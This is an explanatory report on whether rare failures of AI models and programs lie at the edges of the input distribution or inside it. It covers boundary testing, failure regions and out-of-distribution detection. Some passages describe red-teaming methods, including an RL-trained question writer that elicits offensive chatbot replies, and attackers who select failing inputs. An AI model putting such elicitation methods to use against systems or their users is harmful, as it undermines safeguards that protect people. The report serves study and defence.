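# Do rare model failures sit at the edges of the input distribution or inside it?

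## The edge assumption and how it can be tested

Red teaming means deliberately searching for inputs that make a system misbehave. The name comes from cybersecurity, where a red team imitates realistic attacks to find a system's weak points and learn what an adversary could do. In *AI Red Teaming* (2023), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, defined the AI version as a structured process for probing systems for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs and threats to infrastructure. Developers use it to discover risks that nobody had listed and to stress-test existing safeguards, among other purposes given in OpenAI's (2025) white paper on its work with outside red teams.

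Red teamers can try only a small fraction of the inputs an AI system accepts, so they have to choose where to look. Many start with extreme, rare or unfamiliar inputs because they expect systems to break there. Software testers have long worked this way. In boundary value analysis, one of their most common techniques, they try the smallest and largest values in each range of values that a program should treat the same way. If a login name must have 6 to 15 characters, they try lengths such as 5, 6, 15 and 16. They do this because developers are more likely to make mistakes at these values, according to a standard syllabus for certifying testers quoted in *Boundary Value Analysis According to the ISTQB® Foundation Level Syllabus* (Hamburg and Roman, 2025).

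Google's guide *Adversarial Testing for Generative AI* advises AI developers to match ordinary evaluation data to what the model will encounter in the product. It recommends that adversarial test data instead show how the model behaves on "out-of-distribution examples and edge cases" that matter for safety policies. But it also advises testers to start from examples as similar as possible to what the system would encounter in production.

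Some early work on red teaming language models deliberately used natural inputs. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one language model write questions for a chatbot and used a classifier to flag offensive replies. They wanted well-formed natural language, rather than the nonsensical character strings that some automated attacks produce, because it reveals failures that users may run into. They prompted the model for a plain list of questions to ask someone and collected half a million, about 3.7% of which drew an offensive reply.

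### The argument and its gap

Written out, the case for searching the edge first has four steps:

1. The inputs to a system have an edge, which is extreme, rare or unfamiliar, and an interior, which is ordinary.
2. Failure becomes likelier towards the edge.
3. So most failures lie at the edge.
4. So testers should search there.

Step 3 does not follow from step 2. Step 2 is about the local failure rate, which is the probability that the model fails on an input from a given part of the space, while step 3 is about the share of all failures in use that come from that part. Under most definitions, an edge receives few inputs, so it can have a high local failure rate and still supply few of the failures.

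### Failure sets, regions and pockets

An input distribution gives each possible input a probability. The deployment distribution, which covers the inputs a system receives in real use, is the one that matters for counting failures. Software engineers call it the operational profile, which Musa and Ackerman describe in *Quantifying Software Validation* (1989) as a specification of the inputs and their relative frequencies.

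In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) define failures for a simple program that takes one input, returns one result, and always returns the same result for the same input. The failure set is all the inputs on which the program departs from its specification. A failure region is a set of failing inputs that one change to the program would repair. They prefer "failure region" to "fault" or "bug" because programmers can repair the same failure in many ways, and there is often no fact about which line was the real mistake.

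In the login form, for example, a programmer might write "too short if the length equals 5" instead of "too short if the length is at most 5". The program would then accept names of zero to four characters. Those five lengths form one failure region, and correcting one symbol fixes all five. Hamburg and Roman use this error to show a limit of the simplest boundary test. Lengths 5 and 6, on either side of the boundary, both give the right answer, so only a test at a shorter length, such as 4, exposes the error.

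A failure pocket is a small failure region surrounded by correctly handled inputs. Pockets can be extremely small. Musa and Ackerman point out that a single bit out of thousands may separate an input that runs successfully from one that does not. Other failure regions are larger and contiguous. Bishop's *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles* presents experimental and theoretical evidence for these regions, which it calls "blob" defects. Neither description ties a pocket or a blob to the edge of the input space.

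These definitions fit AI models a little loosely. Developers usually repair a model by training it further, which can change its answers to many unrelated inputs, so "one change" is less clear-cut than one corrected symbol. Language models also sample their answers, so the same prompt can fail on one try and pass on the next. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance that a prompt produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability.

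### How local failure rates add up

For a simple program, the total failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all the inputs in the failure set. Nobody can list those inputs one by one, so Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, cut the input space into small cells and add up the cells:

total failure rate = p₁λ₁ + p₂λ₂ + … + pₘλₘ

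Here pᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in part i, and λᵢ is the local failure rate in that part. The formula holds for any division of the space into non-overlapping parts, including a division into just edge and interior.

Suppose the edge receives 1% of use and fails once in 1,000 inputs, while the interior receives 99% and fails once in 50,000.

| | Edge | Interior | Whole system |
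| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability that an input falls here | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Local failure rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50,000 | about 1 in 33,600 |
| Contribution to the total failure rate | 0.00001 | 0.0000198 | 0.0000298 |
| Expected failures in 10 million uses | 100 | 198 | 298 |
| Share of failures | 34% | 66% | 100% |

This system is 50 times as likely to fail on an edge input as on an interior one, so step 2 is true of it. But step 3 is false, because only about a third of its failures occur at the edge.

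The edge holds more than half of the failures only if the ratio of its failure rate to the interior's exceeds the ratio of interior use to edge use. If 1% of use is at the edge, inputs there must fail more than 99 times as often as those in the interior. If only 0.1% of use is at the edge, they must fail more than 999 times as often, and an edge that was still only 50 times as failure-prone would hold just under 5% of the failures. So a tester who narrows "the edge" to more exotic inputs makes step 2 easier to satisfy but step 3 harder.

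Step 4 is also a separate question. In the example, a tester who picks inputs at random needs about 1,000 tests to find a failure at the edge and about 50,000 to find one in the interior. The edge is therefore the better place to start for someone who wants to find any failure. But if the developers repaired every failure at the edge, 198 of the 298 failures would remain.

Frankl and colleagues call the belief in hunting for likely failures "the debugger's intuition". They separate debug testing, which uses inputs that testers think likely to fail, from operational testing, which samples inputs as they occur in real use. They worry that debug testing can waste effort on finding and fixing many failures that almost never happen in operation. But when a program fails very rarely in use, operational testing will very rarely hit a failure, and only debug testing offers some hope of improving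 the program further. How to split a budget between the two depends on costs as well as failure rates.

The chatbot experiment also produced a high local failure rate with an unknown share. Perez and colleagues trained their question-writing model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for questions that drew offensive replies. In the most aggressive setting, the share of questions that drew such replies rose from 3.7% to over 40%, but 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible", as in asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. Most of the questions were therefore testing the same weak spot. How much that spot matters depends on how often real users ask about invisibility, which the 40% figure does not measure. Perez and colleagues advise developers to examine small groups of failures as well as large ones, because a failure that appears in only a few generated questions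 may be more common in deployment.

### Rare in training, rare in use

"Rare" and "unfamiliar" are meaningful only relative to some distribution. There are at least two candidates, the training distribution, from which the model's training data came, and the deployment distribution, from which its inputs in use come. These often differ, sometimes on purpose. Zhao and colleagues note that developers normally collect balanced training data because they want the model to do well on every category, and because they may not yet know how people will use it or may expect that use to change. For example, a road sign classifier might be trained on equal numbers of every sign but deployed where most signs are of a few common types.

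Other differences are unplanned. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that people in production often use a system differently from what its developers assumed. Use also changes over time. For example, questions about a product released after training are unfamiliar to the model but may be ordinary for its users.

This matters for the edge argument because its two middle steps can draw on different distributions. Evidence that models do worse on unfamiliar inputs usually concerns distance from the training data. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists predictable generalisation outside the training distribution as an unsolved problem, which gives step 2 some support. But the weights in the sum come from deployment. If inputs unlike the training data made up 20% of use and failed 50 times as often as the rest, they would account for about 93% of all failures, and step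 3 would hold. These inputs would be at the edge of the training distribution but common in use, so a tester who searched the usage logs for rare inputs would be examining the wrong ones.

### Ordinary users and attackers

Ordinary users want an answer and run into failures by chance, so the frequency of an input in past use is a fair guide to the harm it will do. An attacker instead picks inputs to cause failures. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, distinguishes "Murphy's computer", where programs must survive random errors and mistakes, from "Satan's computer", where an intelligent adversary tries to make things go wrong in the worst way at the worst time.

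The second phrase comes from *Programming Satan's Computer*, in which Anderson and Needham describe a fraud against one of Britain's largest banks. The bank wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip so that cash machines could check it while the mainframe was busy overnight. Nothing linked the PIN to the account number. A criminal with a card-encoding machine put someone else's account number on a card, kept the original PIN, withdrew that person's money, and taught the trick to others. Honest customers do not re-encode their cards, so this input had a frequency of practically zero in ordinary use, and a tester who weighted failures by frequency would have ignored it.

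The same thing happens to the numbers in the table. If one input in 10,000 comes from an attacker who keeps sending a prompt that reliably makes the model fail, those inputs add 0.0001 to the total failure rate, more than three times what all ordinary use contributes.

One response is to count attacks as part of the deployment distribution. In *Towards operational measures of computer security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) wanted to measure how well a system is likely to stay free of breaches under particular operating conditions, including attack. But when developers close one hole, attackers move to another, so last month's attack frequencies predict next month's poorly. Averages mislead for a related reason. A developer may report that an image classifier stays 90% accurate under small hostile changes to its inputs, but *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time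 Canaries* (2026) observes that one can't learn anything from this figure about the samples that are easiest to attack, which are the ones an attacker would like to find.

None of this leads attackers specifically to the edge of the input distribution. The doctored bank card carried a genuine account number and a genuine PIN, both ordinary, and only the pairing was wrong.

### What would count as evidence

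Red-teaming records are weak evidence for step 3, because where testers find failures depends on where they looked. Even a search that covers the edge and the interior equally can mislead. If a red team ran 1,000 random tests in each part of the example system, it would have about a 63% chance of finding at least one failure at the edge and about a 2% chance in the interior. The team would probably report failures only at the edge or none at all, even though two thirds of the system's failures come from the interior.

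Finding a failing input is a different task from measuring how often failures happen. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) makes this distinction for a model's sampled outputs. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) makes a similar one for prompts, contrasting the search for severe failures with an estimate of their probability under a specified prompt distribution. Only measurements of frequency can show what share of failures occur at the edge of the input distribution.

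The direct way to measure the interior failure rate is operational testing, but rare failures take many tests to find. In the example system, a tester would need roughly 150,000 random interior inputs for a 95% chance of seeing even one failure. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) consider a system that fails one time in a billion, which a million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of catching. They recommend testing with a determined adversary instead, because if a powerful attacker cannot make the system fail, that is strong evidence that chance will not either. If the attacker succeeds, though, the developers still do not know how often the failure would occur in ordinary use.

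Failures that first appear after release are also ambiguous. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that red teaming regularly misses failures before deployment. This may be because real users send unusual inputs that testers did not try, but the volume of use alone would produce the same pattern. As Jones and colleagues point out, evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries while deployed models process billions a day, so rare failures can appear in use even when the test queries came from exactly the same distribution.

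Step 2 is easier to check than step 3 because it requires only the local failure rates on both sides of the line, not how much use each side gets. For either check, someone must draw the line before seeing the failures. Engineers often call an input an "edge case" after it has broken something, whether it was rare, extreme or just unforeseen, and under that usage every failure is at the edge by definition.

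## What counts as the edge, and whether it predicts error

Engineers and researchers draw the line between edge and interior in at least five ways. An input may count as being at the edge if:

- one of its features has an extreme value, as in a very long prompt or a very dark photograph
- it lies where the training distribution has low probability density, so that few training examples would fall in a small region around it
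- it lies outside the convex hull of the training data, which is the set of all weighted averages of training examples (in two dimensions, the area inside a rubber band stretched around the data points)
- it is far from the nearest training example
- it combines common features in a way that no training example does.

These definitions often classify the same input differently. Suppose a clinic trains a model on the ages and weights of its patients. The records cover children aged 2 to 12 who weigh 12 to 45 kg, adults aged 20 to 80 who weigh 50 to 110 kg, and a single 16-year-old who weighs 48 kg. The clinic then uses the model on a 40-year-old who weighs 35 kg.

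Neither value is extreme, because the clinic has many 40-year-olds and many patients who weigh 35 kg. The new patient is also inside the convex hull, exactly halfway between a 5-year-old of 18 kg and a 75-year-old of 52 kg. But every 35 kg patient in the records is a child, so nobody there resembles this one. The patient is in the interior by extreme values and by the hull, and at the edge by density, distance and combination. Other patients give other patterns:

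| New patient | Extreme value | Low density | Outside the hull | Far from nearest example | New combination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 years, 35 kg | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 16 years, 48 kg | no | yes | no | no | no |
| 81 years, 75 kg (the records have an 80-year-old of 75 kg) | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| 50 years, 180 kg | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

If the 40-year-old weighed 25 kg, the patient would fall outside the hull, though each value alone would still be common. Distance also depends on the units. If the clinic recorded ages in months, the 81-year-old would be 12 units from the nearest record instead of 1.

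*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) cites a well-known case in which an image classifier failed to recognise cows on the beach because it had learned to rely on backgrounds such as grass. Cows and beaches are both common, and only the combination was new, as with the doctored bank card. But the paper defines extrapolation as going outside the convex hull, so its example and its terminology use different meanings of the edge.

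### What many features do to the definitions

The clinic's model uses two features, but even a small colour photograph has thousands. Suppose inputs are spread evenly over a cube with one dimension for each of d features, and an input counts as extreme if any feature lies in the outer 5% at either end of its range. Each feature has a 90% chance of lying between these ends, so the share of inputs that are extreme is 1 − 0.9^d. That is 19% with two features, 65% with ten and 99.997% with a hundred.

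With a hundred features, almost every input is at the edge. Almost all failures will be there too, unless the few interior inputs fail enormously more often, so knowing that failures are at the edge no longer helps a tester decide where to look. To keep 95% of inputs in the interior, the tester would have to shrink the outer band from 5% to about 0.026% at each end. Real features are correlated, which slows this effect, but the right cut-off still depends on the number of features.

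New combinations become common for a similar reason. Thirty yes-or-no features have over a billion possible combinations, so a million training examples can cover less than 0.1% of them. The definition is useful only if testers limit it to small combinations. For example, there are 1,740 ways to set two of the thirty features, and a tester could check which ones are missing from the training data.

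Density fails as a measure of the edge for a different reason. With many features, typical samples can lie where the density is far below its peak. Take a Gaussian distribution in which every feature independently follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its density is highest at the centre, where every feature is 0. A sample's squared distance from the centre is the sum of d squared features, each of which averages 1, so most samples lie near distance √d. With a hundred features, that distance is 10, and the density there is about 5 × 10²¹ times lower than at the centre. Samples still gather there because the region near the centre has so little volume. Fewer than one in ten trillion samples falls within distance 5.

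The input with the highest probability density can be one that never occurs. If engineers fit a Gaussian to a collection of photographs, the highest-density image is the pixel-by-pixel average, a blur that resembles none of them. Distances also become harder to tell apart when inputs have many features. With a hundred independent standard normal features, two random samples are typically about 14 apart, and the nearest of 10,000 training examples would be roughly 11 away.

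Density also depends on how engineers describe an input. For example, the density of prompt lengths usually peaks at one length if they count words and at another if they take the logarithm of the count, although the prompts are the same. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give this dependence as one reason why low density does not show that an input came from a different distribution.

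They illustrate another reason with two bell curves, one centred on 0 for the training data and one centred on 2 for foreign data. The training data are equally dense at −2 and 2. But at 2 the foreign data are about seven times as dense as the training data, while at −2 they are about 400 times less dense. Telling which inputs are foreign therefore requires some knowledge of where foreign inputs come from, which the training data do not contain.

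### The dispute over the convex hull

Many people in machine learning believe that neural networks interpolate well and extrapolate badly, a view that *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) calls a "folk-theory". If interpolation means staying within the training data in some sense, this view supports step 2 of the edge argument, that failure becomes more likely towards the edge.

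In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) treated the convex hull of the training data as the edge and argued that new inputs almost never fall inside it. They start from a theorem about points drawn uniformly at random from a d-dimensional ball. When d is large, a new point will probably fall outside the hull of the existing points unless there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d of them. In 100 dimensions, that is about 11 trillion points.

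They then checked real images from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small photographs) and ImageNet (larger photographs). They cropped or shrank the images to vary the number of pixel values, and measured the share of test images inside the hull of the training images. That share fell exponentially as the number of pixel values grew, and was negligible well before the images reached full size.

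Balestriero and colleagues tested whether new images fall inside the hull after a trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, has summarised each image in 512 numbers. When they picked ten of those numbers at random, 90% to 95% of test images were inside the hull. With thirty, the figure was 14% for MNIST, 1% for ImageNet and zero for CIFAR. They concluded that deployed models are nearly always extrapolating and that, since these models often perform very well, being outside the hull is a poor predictor of whether a model will fail.

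Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) replied in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepting the geometry but questioning the choice of space. If a curved wire has a training example at each end, a new example halfway along it is between the two when position is measured along the wire. But the hull of the two ends is the straight line joining them, and the new example is not on that line. Predicting on new examples can therefore look like extrapolation when data with few underlying degrees of freedom curve through a space with many dimensions.

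To find those degrees of freedom, Bonnasse-Gahot trained small classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and froze them. He then trained an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input through a narrow layer and rebuilds it, on the 128 numbers in each classifier's last hidden layer. He fed the rebuilt numbers back into the classifier. If its accuracy did not drop, the narrow layer had kept everything the classifier needed. The method recovered the right number of dimensions when tested on artificial data where that number was known.

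Eight numbers, and sometimes only four, were enough for the real images. In these small spaces, nearly all test images were inside the convex hull of the training images. Both sides can therefore be right. According to *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, most predictions are probably close to interpolation along the curved surface where the data lie, and also extrapolation by the convex-hull definition.

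Bonnasse-Gahot also tested whether hull membership or distance predicts errors. He widened the narrow layer to 16 numbers, which put about half of the test images outside the hull, and fitted a regression that predicted correct answers from hull membership and distance to the nearest training image. Distance was the main predictor, and hull membership had no reliable effect across the networks and datasets he tried. Images close to the training data tended to be classified correctly even outside the hull, and images far from the training data were more error-prone even inside it. For some distance measures, the weakest networks on CIFAR-10 did not follow this pattern.

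This is good evidence for step 2 if "edge" means far from the nearest training example, at least in small image classifiers. But he measured distance in the classifier's own hidden layer or in the compressed version of it. By that stage the network has begun sorting images into categories, so an ordinary-looking dog that it will mistake for a cat may be far from the other dogs. The result therefore shows that misclassified images are unusual once the network has processed them, but not that a tester could find them beforehand by looking for unusual photographs.

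Accuracy also falls when the images themselves become less familiar. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) took a network trained on handwritten digits and tested it on printed ones. The network recognised seven of the ten digits fairly well and the other three poorly. It did better where the printed digits were more similar to the training data, by a measure taken from the network itself.

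### Whether spotting unfamiliar inputs spots errors

A stronger version of the edge view is that a model fails on whatever it has not learned. The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) says that a model given an input it was not trained on "will answer incorrectly". If that were true, a monitor could prevent errors by rejecting out-of-distribution inputs, which in this report means inputs from outside the training distribution. Many researchers build detectors for such inputs.

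Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, tested how well this would work. They used image classifiers with two architectures and three sets of training data, and paired each training set with nine sets of out-of-distribution images:

- three contained kinds of object that the classifier had no category for
- three contained ordinary test images that the researchers had brightened, blurred or pixelated
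- three contained adversarial images, which have small alterations designed to cause errors.

This gave 27 datasets and, with the two architectures, 54 experiments. Because they knew where every image came from, they could simulate a perfect detector that rejects every out-of-distribution image and accepts everything else. They measured its recall, the fraction of misclassified images that it rejects, and its precision, the fraction of rejected images that the classifier would have misclassified.

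Suppose the edge is the set of out-of-distribution images, and a perfect detector of those images is used to predict failures. Its recall is the share of test failures that fall at the edge, and its precision is the failure rate at the edge. These two quantities are confused in the edge argument.

For unknown objects, precision was always 1 because the classifier could not give a right answer. But the median recall was below 0.93, so in at least half of these experiments more than 7% of the errors were on ordinary test images. For altered and adversarial images, recall was even lower, and precision also dropped because the classifiers got many of these images right.

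The recall figures depend on how many out-of-distribution images the researchers put in the test. One of their classifiers got 93.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images right, but it fails on every image of an unknown object. If half of its inputs were unknown objects, they would cause 94% of its errors. If only 1% were, they would cause about 14%, and a detector that flagged only the unknown objects would miss the other 86% of errors.

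The same classifier also got 127 of its 50,000 training images wrong. Those images are inside the hull and at distance zero from the training data, so by both definitions they are as far from the edge as an input can be. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes one way such gaps can arise, in which engineers choose the training settings that give the best overall score and end up with a model that never learned one particular traffic sign.

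When the images were brightened by factors of 2, 3 and 4, the classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80%, 55% and 38%, respectively. This supports step 2, but there is no obvious brightness at which the images become out-of-distribution. Guérin and colleagues suggest that one could call a set of images out-of-distribution when accuracy on it falls below a chosen threshold. This would remove the ambiguity, but it would also make step 2 true by definition.

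They also compared six real detectors and found that the best at spotting out-of-distribution images were not reliably the best at spotting errors. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) similarly reports that methods tuned for out-of-distribution detection generally do worse at detecting failures. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) found that one change to a classifier's training made it better at flagging handwritten digits as foreign to a collection of photographs, but worse at flagging its own mistakes on the photographs.

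Li, Sha and colleagues then combined two scores, one for unfamiliarity and one for the classifier's confidence in its answer. Adding the unfamiliarity score helped a good deal when the foreign images were very different from the training data, but very little when they were similar. They counted a failure whenever the system accepted a foreign image. This suits images with no correct category, but it would be too strict for a slightly blurred photo of a cat, which the system could still classify correctly.

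One problem is that the detectors measure unfamiliarity only indirectly, usually through a classifier's internal features or its confidence. Li, Lu and colleagues show that both can mislead. They trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network had never needed to tell cats from dogs, so their features overlapped, and a standard distance score separated the dogs from the training categories barely better than chance. The classifiers they tested were also unusually unsure about the many ordinary ImageNet photographs that contain several objects, even though these came from the training distribution.

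Han and Zhang (2025), in *Unveiling AI's Blind Spots*, instead trained one network to predict when another would misclassify an image. They chose this over out-of-distribution detection because models can fail on familiar data and succeed on unfamiliar data. One of their classifiers got about 24% of ordinary ImageNet test images wrong, so it often failed inside the input distribution. The best predictors were trained on adversarial images rather than noisy or blurred ones, which suggests that how strange an image looks does not capture all the patterns in a model's errors.

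### Unusual prompts and wrong answers

Testing the edge assumption on language models is harder because outsiders can rarely compare a prompt with the training data. Developers often keep the data secret, and published datasets are usually too large for the calculations that image researchers use, as Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) note in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*.

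Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, got around this by using other measures of how unusual a question was. They took 300 templates for word problems in school mathematics, finance and engineering, such as one about how long a cook needs to peel and sauté a given number of shrimps. They made 1,000 versions of each problem by changing names, numbers and other details but not the logic. They then tested whether models were more likely to get the unusual versions wrong.

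One of their scores, perplexity, is higher when the model assigns the question's wording a lower probability, so it is similar to the density definition. Another is the distance, measured with the model's numerical codes for the words, between the question and other versions from the same template that the model had answered correctly. They also measured how far the model's answer was from its correct answers to other versions. The table gives the chance that a wrongly answered version scores higher than a correctly answered version of the same problem, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

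| What the score measures | Range across three Llama models and three subjects |
| --- | --- |
| Perplexity of the question | 0.49–0.54 |
| Distance of the question from correctly answered questions | 0.53–0.58 |
| Distance of the answer from correct answers | 0.67–0.87 |

Errors were therefore hardly more common on unusual questions than on ordinary ones, but much more common among unusual answers. This fits the above reading of Bonnasse-Gahot's result, in which the useful signal also appears only after the model has processed the input.

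This evidence has some limits. The versions of a problem differ only in details, so the experiment doesn't test much larger departures, such as a rare language or an unfamiliar task. The models date from 2024. A separate regression across all the engineering templates did link perplexity to errors. For one model, a one-standard-deviation increase in perplexity cut the odds of a correct answer by about two thirds. Unfamiliarity may matter more in the engineering templates than the table suggests.

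Mondorf and colleagues also searched for the versions that made a model's answers most unusual. Compared with the original school problems, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B lost 2.2% in accuracy on randomly chosen versions and 9.0% on the versions the search explored. Both sets drew on the same lists of everyday names and numbers, so a tester looking only for strange questions would have had little reason to try the harder ones.

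Liu and colleagues adapted two out-of-distribution scores from image classification to catch wrong answers from a small Llama model. On commonsense questions, the better one ranked a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one about 69% of the time, compared with 63% for the answer's perplexity. The adapted score measures how close the model came to choosing a different next word at each step. So although it comes from out-of-distribution detection, it reflects the model's uncertainty about its answer, not how unusual the question is.

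*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) lists unfamiliar prompts as one of several causes of error. Its example is whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, a question that may be rare in training data and may mislead some models. It also lists false statements in the training data, which models can learn and repeat. A model that repeats a popular misconception may be wrong about a question that its training data covered many times.

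## Where faults lie in conventional software

Researchers can sometimes identify every input that makes a conventional program fail, which nobody can yet do for a large neural network. Conventional software therefore offers some of the clearest evidence of where failures lie. That evidence supports testers' habit of trying boundary values, but many of the boundaries that matter are inside the input space rather than at its edges.

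### Boundaries inside a program

Suppose a company sells water and electricity, and takes 20% off the electricity charge for customers who use at least 10 units of water in a month. Hierons, in *Avoiding Coincidental Correctness in Boundary Value Analysis*, uses a specification like this. If water costs £3 a unit and electricity £1, the program might be:

```
if water >= 10:
    bill = 3 * water + 0.8 * electricity
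else:
    bill = 3 * water + electricity
```

In a computation fault, a program applies the wrong formula to a whole group of inputs. For example, if a programmer types 0.9 instead of 0.8 in the formula for discounted electricity bills, every customer in the discount group who uses any electricity gets a wrong bill, so almost any test from that group will expose the mistake.

In a domain fault, both formulas are right but the line between them is in the wrong place. If the programmer writes `water > 10`, the program overcharges only customers who use exactly 10 units. If the programmer writes `water >= 12` and the company bills in whole units, customers who use 10 or 11 units lose their discount. Only inputs between the intended and actual lines fail, so the failures sit next to a boundary. Tests at 5 and 20 units would miss both mistakes, but a boundary value test at 10 units would catch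 either one.

The boundary at 10 units of water lies inside the input space, and if a typical household uses about that much, `water > 10` fails on one of the most common inputs the program receives. The boundary separates two cases in the company's rules, and the inputs near it can be common or rare. Other boundaries lie at the edge of the input space, such as the longest file name that a server accepts.

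Hierons also shows that a test can sit exactly on the boundary and still miss the fault. A customer who uses 10 units of water and no electricity gets the same bill under both formulas, because 20% of zero is zero. This test can't reveal that the discount starts too late, however far the programmer has moved the boundary. Hierons calls this coincidental correctness. The extreme value of zero electricity hides a failure that an ordinary amount would reveal.

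### How well boundary tests find real faults

Reid (1997), in *Software Component Testing*, measured this on an operational avionics system of about 20,000 lines of code. He used problem reports to identify faults in its modules, the small units that make up the system. For each fault, he worked out all the inputs that would make the module fail and all the inputs that a tester following each technique could have chosen. He compared the two sets to calculate the probability that the technique would find the fault, so the result didn't depend on any particular tester's luck or skill.

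In equivalence partitioning, testers pick a value from anywhere in each range of inputs that the program should treat the same way.

| Technique | Tests per module | Average probability of finding a fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boundary value analysis | 13.6 | 0.79 |
| Equivalence partitioning | 7.6 | 0.33 |
| Random inputs | 8 | 0.33 |
| Random inputs | about 50,000 | 0.79 |

Boundary tests did best. The two rows for random inputs also show how much the faults differed in the share of inputs they affected. If that share had been the same for every fault, and 8 random tests had a 33% chance of finding one, about 31 tests would have raised the chance to 79%. It took some 50,000, so a few random tests must have been enough to find some faults, while others affected only a tiny share of inputs, such as customers who use exactly 10 units.

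Reid tried two versions of boundary value analysis, one of which concentrated more on the extremes of the input domain, and found little difference in how well they performed. If the failures had gathered at the extremes, the version that concentrated more on them would probably have done noticeably better.

The study covers a single system, whose developers had already run tests that exercised every branch of the code. The remaining faults were ones that such tests had missed, which may have favoured boundary value analysis. Reid later found that three of the faults had escaped the developers only because of errors in their test set-up. Without them, the average for boundary tests fell slightly to 0.75 and the average for equivalence partitioning dropped to 0.16, so the gap widened.

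Reid counted every fault equally, whether it would cause a failure on every flight or almost never. His results therefore show that inputs near a program's internal boundaries are a good place to look for faults, but not what share of in-flight failures came from those inputs.

### Blocks, strips and points

*Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Leung and Mak, 2004) describes three patterns of failing inputs for programs with numeric inputs. In a block pattern, the failing inputs are concentrated in one or a few regions. In a strip pattern, they form a narrow band. In a point pattern, they are single inputs or very small regions scattered over the whole input space. *Adaptive Random Testing Based on Two-Point Partitioning* (Mao, 2012) gives code that could produce each pattern, and the examples below are similar.

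| Pattern | Code | Mistake | Inputs that fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Block | `if (20<=x && x<=30 && 40<=y && y<=50)` | wrong calculation inside the branch | a rectangle |
| Strip | `if (x+y > 3)` | should be `x+y > 4` | the band where x + y is above 3 and at most 4 |
| Point | `if (x%10==0 && y%10==0)` | wrong calculation inside the branch | pairs in which both numbers are multiples of 10 |

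None of these patterns has to lie at the edge. The block lies wherever the branch applies, which could be a corner or the centre.

The strip comes from an example by Chen and colleagues in which x and y each range from 0 to 10. It cuts across one corner of the square and covers 3.5% of it. But if the correct condition had been `x+y > 10` and the programmer had written `x+y > 9`, the same kind of mistake would have produced a strip through the middle covering 9.5%.

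For the point pattern, suppose x and y are whole numbers from 0 to 99 and the edge is again the outer 5% at either end of each range. The edge contains 19% of all inputs and 19% of the failing ones, so an edge input is exactly as likely to fail as an interior one.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2020) report in *Identification of Failure Regions for Programs with Numeric Inputs* that several groups of researchers have independently found that failing inputs tend to form contiguous regions. They also cite earlier work which concluded that blocks and strips of failing inputs are more common than points. Some testers therefore space their tests evenly, since two tests close together will often give the same result.

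### How a fault projects back onto the inputs

Bishop studied why failing inputs cluster in this way. He used two programs that implemented the same function for deciding when to shut down a nuclear reactor. For each of 30 known faults, he started from an input that failed, varied two of its values while holding the others fixed, and plotted which combinations also failed. He repeated this for 15 two-dimensional slices. All 30 faults occupied contiguous regions, which he calls "blobs" although many were angular and elongated.

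To see where these shapes come from, suppose a program adds two inputs, x and y, to get z, and later mishandles any z between 50 and 51. The fault covers one short interval of z, but many pairs of inputs produce a z in that interval, including 25 and 25.5, 1 and 49.5, and 50 and 0.5. Plotted against x and y, the failing inputs form a diagonal band that runs through the middle of the input space from one side to the other. With more than two inputs, the band becomes a thin slab that usually lies at an angle to all the axes.

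In the reactor programs, z was reactor power. The programs calculated it from several of their inputs, and faults in or after this calculation tended to follow contours of equal power. A program might fail at an extreme power produced by readings that are not individually extreme, so a tester who looked at one reading at a time could easily see nothing unusual.

Some faults depended on only one or two input variables. One of these made the program fail on about 1 in 10,000 random inputs, but on every input in some of Bishop's slices, because he had fixed the relevant variables there at failing values. The failure region was narrow along those variables but spanned the full range of the others, so it included points at the edge and in the interior of the input space.

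A single fault can also cause failures in many separate regions of the input space if the value calculated before it jumps or goes up and down as the input changes. This explains the point pattern. For example, the remainder `x%10` is 0 when x is 0, 10, 20 and so on, so a program that mishandles a remainder of 0 fails at scattered inputs.

Later steps in the program can hide part of the failure region, an effect Bishop calls error masking. If a program caps its output at 100, the output is the same whether an earlier step correctly produces 120 or wrongly produces 150. If it takes the larger of two numbers, an error that makes one of them too small does no harm as long as the other is larger than the correct value.

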